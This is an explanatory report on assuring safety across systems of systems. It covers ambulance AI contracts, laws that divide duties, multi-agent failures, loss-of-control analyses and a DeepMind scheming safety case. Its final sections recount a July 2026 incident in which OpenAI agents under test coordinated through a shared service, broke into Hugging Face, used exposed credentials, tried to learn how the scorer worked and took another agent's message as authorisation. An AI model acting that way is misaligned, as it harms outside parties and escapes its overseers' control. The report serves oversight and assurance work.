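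Departures from procedure sometimes protect patients. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they start. In an emergency, or when a doctor is too busy to write one, a nurse may begin on the doctor's spoken advice and receive the prescription later. A new AI system that could not start without an electronic prescription would enforce the rule but could delay urgent treatment, as could a contract that required nurses to always follow procedure.

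An organisation can instead make claims about things it controls and can measure. The ambulance service can promise enough staff, training that includes wrong and missing alerts, and a limit on workload. It can then report how often handlers acted on correct alerts in those conditions. To show with 95% confidence that they do so at least 95% of the time, it would need handlers to act on all of 59 independent correct alerts, or on 92 of 93. These results would apply only to similar staff and workloads.

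This makes the promise about handlers similar to the promise about the AI. The supplier can't guarantee that its model will recognise the next arrest either. It can only report the share of arrests the model recognised in tests. But handlers, unlike the model, can change how they work when they learn that someone is counting their responses. They may also be afraid to disagree with the AI. Habli and colleagues note that people cannot exercise effective oversight in an organisation where they do not feel safe doing so. The evidence should therefore include cases in which handlers overruled the AI and what happened to those handlers afterwards.

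The employer should make these promises, since the handlers do not set their own workload or choose the alert threshold.

### Who owns the case for the whole

Someone has to own the overall safety case, decide whether the combined evidence is good enough, and be accountable for that decision. Who can do this depends on the type of system of systems.

| Type | Likely owner of the overall case | Main difficulty |
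|---|---|---|
| Directed | The central management | It may judge its own work too kindly without an independent assessor |
| Acknowledged | The designated manager, with each constituent's owner answering for its own sub-case | An owner may withhold evidence or refuse a change |
| Collaborative | A joint body, if the members create one | Nobody has to pay for tests of the interactions |
| Virtual | Nobody | Each owner can argue only about its own constituent and what others may do to it |

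An ambulance service that uses a hosted AI is in roughly the second position. It can decide whether to use the product but cannot control the supplier's other customers or release schedule. The service is still the natural owner of the overall case, because it manages the handlers and crews and can switch the AI off. The supplier would be responsible for the sub-case about its model.

If several firms on a building site share only a protocol, they would have to create an owner. They could appoint a safety board and agree that no machine may enter the shared area until the board has accepted the evidence. The board would need the power to keep machines out, because otherwise its approval would be little more than advice.

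The owner also needs someone else to examine the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish developers from assessors, who review the case without rebuilding it but may commission independent analyses. Lee and colleagues propose a registry through which agencies could share verified AI safety cases, so that oversight bodies can follow changes between versions. The registry would make it easier to see when two owners rely on incompatible assumptions, but it would not give anyone authority to resolve the conflict.

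### How three official texts divide the duties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a named organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, to be responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The entity is normally the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may hold both roles. The Act empowers regulators to obtain safety information and makes it an offence for these organisations to withhold it or give false information.

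Under the Act, a person in the vehicle who could take over is generally not liable for driving offences while the vehicle drives itself, but can become liable again after the vehicle has signalled them to take control and the time allowed has passed. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls counts as high-risk. Its provider must allow for human oversight, which includes helping the people who oversee the AI to remain aware of automation bias. An ambulance service that used the AI would be the "deployer" under the Act, and would have to give those people training, authority and support, monitor the AI's use, and tell the provider about serious problems. If the service substantially modified the AI, it could also take on the provider's duties.

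The AI Act also requires an agreement that resembles part of an assume-guarantee contract. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This could include a model developer's promise to report updates. But the agreement is for one provider's system, so it need not cover how that system interacts with another provider's product in the same call centre.

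JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is internal policy rather than law. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the principle of responsibility, the ministry must define who is responsible for each element of an AI-enabled system and who owns its risks throughout the system's life. This also applies to systems that combine AI and other components from several suppliers.

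The defence policy comes closest to requiring one owner for the whole system, partly because one ministry buys and uses the equipment. The Automated Vehicles Act is clearer than the AI Act about who is responsible for a machine's behaviour at a particular moment. If a handler misses an alert in a crowded call centre, the cause may be the provider's threshold, the deployer's staffing or the combination of the two. The AI Act does not settle in advance which it is. None of the three texts requires independent owners to produce a joint safety case for everything they operate together.

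### The moral crumple zone

When several organisations share responsibility, the operator is often the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the expense of a person who had limited control.

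One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when a valve received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the early blame fell on them. A safety case that relied on their judgement should have included evidence that the control room gave them the information they needed.

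An operator can also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She could probably have prevented the crash, so she was not blameless. But Uber had relied on a person to watch an automated car for long periods without adequate safeguards against inattention.

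The British Act reduces this danger by protecting a user while the vehicle drives itself. The danger remains at the handover, when a user who has been reading may have little time to understand the road. The protection is fair only if tests show that ordinary users can take over in the time allowed.

In the ambulance contract, a sentence such as "the handler is responsible for the final decision" would probably make the handler a crumple zone. It assigns responsibility without showing that the handler has enough time, reliable information and the authority to disagree with the AI. The contract could instead make the service responsible for missed alerts when a handler has more than 12 calls an hour, and the supplier responsible when the screen fails to show that the AI cannot analyse a call. The handler would still be responsible for ignoring a clear alert during a manageable shift.

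## Many AI agents inside and between organisations

The contract between the ambulance service and its AI supplier depends on each part having a known job. Only the AI raises alerts, and only the handler gives instructions. An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running programs or sending messages. Agents are harder to write into such a contract because the same agent may do different jobs, such as drafting a letter and later changing a database.

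General-purpose agents differ from the parts of earlier systems in several ways that matter to an assurer:

- Their roles are not fixed. At the Volvo quarry, engineers could list which controller may command which machine. Some agent systems create new agents during a task and write a role for each one, so a diagram of who controls whom may be out of date before an analyst has finished it.
- They communicate freely. The quarry's machines exchange a limited set of messages, but agents can write to one another in ordinary language, and any message may contain a mistake or an instruction that nobody planned for.
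- Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so they tend to fail on the same cases.
- Their tools reach systems that belong to others. An agent with a password and an internet connection can act on a service whose owner has never heard of it and has agreed to nothing.

Shared weaknesses can remove the benefit of consulting several agents. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer in 5% of cases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If they are copies that always fail together, the majority is wrong in 5% of cases, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look well checked.

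### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Suppose a company uses two agents. One can read personnel files but cannot send anything outside the company. The other answers emails from the public but cannot open the files. A tester who examines either agent alone will find that it cannot leak a personnel file.

The company then lets the two agents exchange messages. A member of the public asks when an employee will be back from sick leave, and the email agent passes the question to the personnel agent. The personnel agent answers as it would for any colleague, and the email agent sends the answer to the member of the public. Both agents have kept to their permissions, but the company has disclosed private medical information.

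Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Besides shared weaknesses, they describe five ways groups of agents fail. Errors can spread between agents, and messages can lose information or repeat in a loop. Agents may agree with each other too readily, make wrong assumptions about what the others know, or complete their own tasks at the expense of the whole.

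In one of their examples, a manufacturer uses a chain of agents to manage its supplies. The first agent forecasts demand well but misreads a bar chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for ten times the material the company needs. The production agent then receives the same inflated forecast. Unlike in the leak of the personnel file, one agent did make an error here, and the group acted on it. A person in the purchasing department might have called to check the figure. A simple limit on order size would also have stopped the error, without any improvement to the models.

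Groups of agents can also be safer than single agents. Reid and colleagues note that several agents can vote or average their answers, which corrects individual errors if the agents don't all make the same ones.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues more generally that current safety methods mostly govern how one model responds to one input, so even if every model complies, nobody has shown that the network of models is under control. This reasoning is sound, but it is not evidence of how often groups of safe agents cause harm.

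Reid and colleagues limit their advice to groups of agents that one organisation configures and controls. Such a group is therefore a system rather than a system of systems, however many agents it contains. They expect the problems to multiply when agents belong to different organisations, whose goals may conflict.

### Three safety methods applied to an AI developer

Some of the most capable agents work inside the companies that develop them, where they write code and run experiments. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) asked whether established safety methods could find dangers there that tests of the models might miss. They studied a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses an agent to write code for its own systems. They considered the danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer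 reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They drew the boundary around the company because the risk is especially acute where AI can change its developer's code and perhaps the systems for training and testing AI. They treated society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder outside the boundary, because they thought mixing the company's losses with the public's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. A stolen model, for example, is lost property for the company, but for everyone else it may mean that the technology spreads uncontrolled.

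This boundary suits a company that wants to know what to repair. But it leaves out the owners of outside services that an agent might reach, although they could be harmed and could help stop the harm.

#### Gaps in the published rules

The first method was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which is related to STPA and is used to examine a written description of how a system is supposed to run. AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from developers' safety frameworks, other official reports and current law. They then checked whether each control had someone to apply it and a way to tell whether it had worked.

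They found about 50 points on which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. These were not 50 missing safeguards. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, and most of the points there concerned whether a control was adequate, for instance whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of new code. The documents were much less detailed about who is in charge:

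- Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out. They included assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the AI.
- Four controls, such as those that limit the agent's access, enforced rules that nobody was publicly responsible for writing and updating.
- One named party could extend the AI's use before an audit, but no named party had the matching power to reduce it.

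A developer may have people who do all of this without announcing it, and Carlucci and colleagues do not deny this. But an outside assurer cannot rely on a role that no public document mentions. Carlucci and colleagues consider the lack of public information about risk assessments especially significant, because the law requires these assessments and outsiders should be able to verify them.

#### Delay

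An STPA analysis of the instruction to shut down an agent found that it can be unsafe if it arrives after the agent has already done harm. This can happen without anything breaking, because the warning may reach the safety staff late, or they may understand it at once but need too long to get a decision.

The published controls included monitoring with a 30-minute delay. If an agent makes one change a minute and staff need another hour to agree to stop it, it will have made 90 changes by then. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe monitoring that examines an agent's work after the session has ended, so a warning about a piece of code may arrive after a reviewer has accepted it.

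#### Gradual erosion

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to ask how controls that work as designed could weaken through ordinary use. They describe four patterns:

- Several controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have not caught anything lately, and review more code in the same time.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring still has settings that suited the old one.
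- The agent's own code and tests accumulate until they become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check that the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

When several controls weaken together, the combined effect can be much larger than the decline in any one of them. Suppose a harmful change has to pass automated tests, a human reviewer and a monitor, and each independently misses 10% of such changes. One harmful change in 1,000 gets through. If work pressure raises each miss rate to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through, a 27-fold increase from tripling each miss rate.

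Neither a test of the model nor a description of the controls would reveal this decline, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking measures over time, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since some of the figures could help an attacker.

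#### How much weight the study can bear

The study shows how a developer could lose control, but not that any developer is losing it. Analysts are supposed to use FRAM to observe real work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public accounts of how the work should go. They did not rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each might occur. They also acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

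They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, which may have influenced what they considered. They report two patterns that they discarded, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management. FRAM is also poorly suited to an AI agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid the monitoring, because the method assumes that variations arise from people and machines trying to do their jobs.

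#### An earlier STPA study

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already applied STPA to an agent that helps a developer's researchers and has access to confidential code. He also drew the boundary around the company, with the internet outside it. He focused on one loss, the leak of the company's intellectual property, and on the controls directly around the agent. Carlucci and colleagues added both the people who maintain the rules and the slow changes in how staff apply them.

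Both studies identified a late shutdown as a hazard. Their agreement is only modest confirmation, since they used the same method on similar imagined companies. Mylius also noted that an agent might use stored files to keep information that a memory reset should have removed, which a test of the agent's answers could easily miss.

To support the method, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google itself estimates that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI.

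Both studies concern agents that work for a company's staff. Companies also run agents to test them, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in such a test.

### How a Google DeepMind safety case defined its system

An assurer can judge a safety case only if it is clear which system the case covers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, and one of their main criticisms was that it did not make this clear. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were both highly skilled at acting covertly and sufficiently aware of its own situation. It uses test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro does not meet both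 conditions.

The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and other software around it. DeepMind had not stated how many copies would run or what would happen to the argument after an update. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and services such as Android and Gmail.

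The reviewers therefore drew their own model of the system, with 11 components that included human reviewers, memory, tools and monitors. They reported that DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. The others can change what the language model is able to do. For example, instructions and stored notes may contain information about its situation that it could not work out in a test.

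The reviewers accept DeepMind's rationale for this choice as understandable. If a model lacks the abilities that scheming requires, an assurer has less need to examine everything around it. The reviewers also understood that DeepMind had deliberately made its main claim broad, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims. DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misaligned AI as exploratory. The reviewers could not establish whether the case had supported a decision to use the model or was only research, but they judged it by the stricter standard for such decisions.

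That standard may be too strict for a research paper, but the question of what "the model" includes would still need an answer. The review does not independently support the study by Carlucci and colleagues, because Fillingham and Walpole worked on both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gives the findings of two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research.

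#### The evaluation and the agents

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use security weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The set contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 were impossible, which the designers had not intended.

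The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all obtained software through the same internal service. One agent used that service to leave a request for help. Others found the request and began using the service as a message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than six days, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the tasks they discussed during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

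OpenAI describes the agents' search for answers on the internet as a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the attack itself was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done so. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

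The group did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on a task but would give the others information. Messages between agents also changed what individual agents did. In one case, an agent had ruled out running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems in its written reasoning. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

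Of the 533 agents that METR found on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents instead wrote that the activity was unethical and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

#### The people who could have stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board during training and agents reaching the internet without permission. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

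On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood how much the messages mattered. Agents created a new board the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and notified the company. Hugging Face had therefore ended the attack almost a week before OpenAI, the agents' owner, knew about it.

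The agents had also used passwords and similar credentials that some of Hugging Face's customers had left exposed on the internet. The outcome depended on OpenAI's evaluation, Hugging Face's security and those customers' habits, and the parties had no shared plan for such an event. In Maier's classification, this arrangement is closest to a virtual system of systems.

#### How far the reports can be relied on

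METR's investigators saw about 1,300 detailed records of what agents had done and written, and the two reports agree on the main events. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential information from the report. They left much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is probably not invented, because it is unfavourable to OpenAI, but it may be incomplete.

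### What a test of one model could have found

Some of these findings concern how a model behaves, and OpenAI could have looked for them with a single agent. Others depend on the number of agents, the shared service or the people in charge.

| Finding | What a test of one model could supply | What needed a wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents went on trying to cheat when they could not solve a task | Most of it: give an agent an impossible task and see whether it stops | How many tasks in the evaluation were impossible |
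| An agent treated another agent's message as permission | The tendency, if testers plant such a message | How many agents could send and receive messages |
| Hundreds of agents joined and divided the work | Very little | A trial with many agents on the same infrastructure |
| "Isolated" agents could write to the same service | Nothing | A map of the services that agents share |
| Staff saw warnings, but the evaluations went on | Nothing | An analysis of who receives alerts and who can stop a run |
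| Hugging Face's systems were open to this attack | Nothing | Information from Hugging Face and its customers |

The first two rows give good reason to test and train models. A model that stops when a task is impossible, or ignores instructions from strangers, is safer in every setting, including those no analyst has examined. OpenAI is now training its models to do both.

A test of one model can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent leaves a message for other agents in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. In 30,000 runs, the behaviour would occur about 30 times, and one message that other agents can read may be enough to start a message board.

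How dangerously a model behaves in a test also depends on how its developer runs it. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. But it could have discovered that the evaluation lacked this monitoring simply by comparing a list of its agent runs with a list of the runs that the monitors covered.

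An alert would also have needed a quick response. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At the average rate during the incident, agents would post roughly 280 messages in that time. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. A month before the attack, Carlucci and colleagues had found that the frameworks they studied did not publicly name anyone with the power to pause an AI. They had not predicted the incident, but it would have been useful to ask who held that power at OpenAI.

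An analyst could have found the channel by identifying which services many agents could both write to and read from, and which of those services could reach the internet. This would not have required predicting conversations between the 1,200 agents, which formed about 719,000 possible pairs. OpenAI could have made both checks without running a model, and could have cut the connection without the cooperation of Hugging Face or anyone else.
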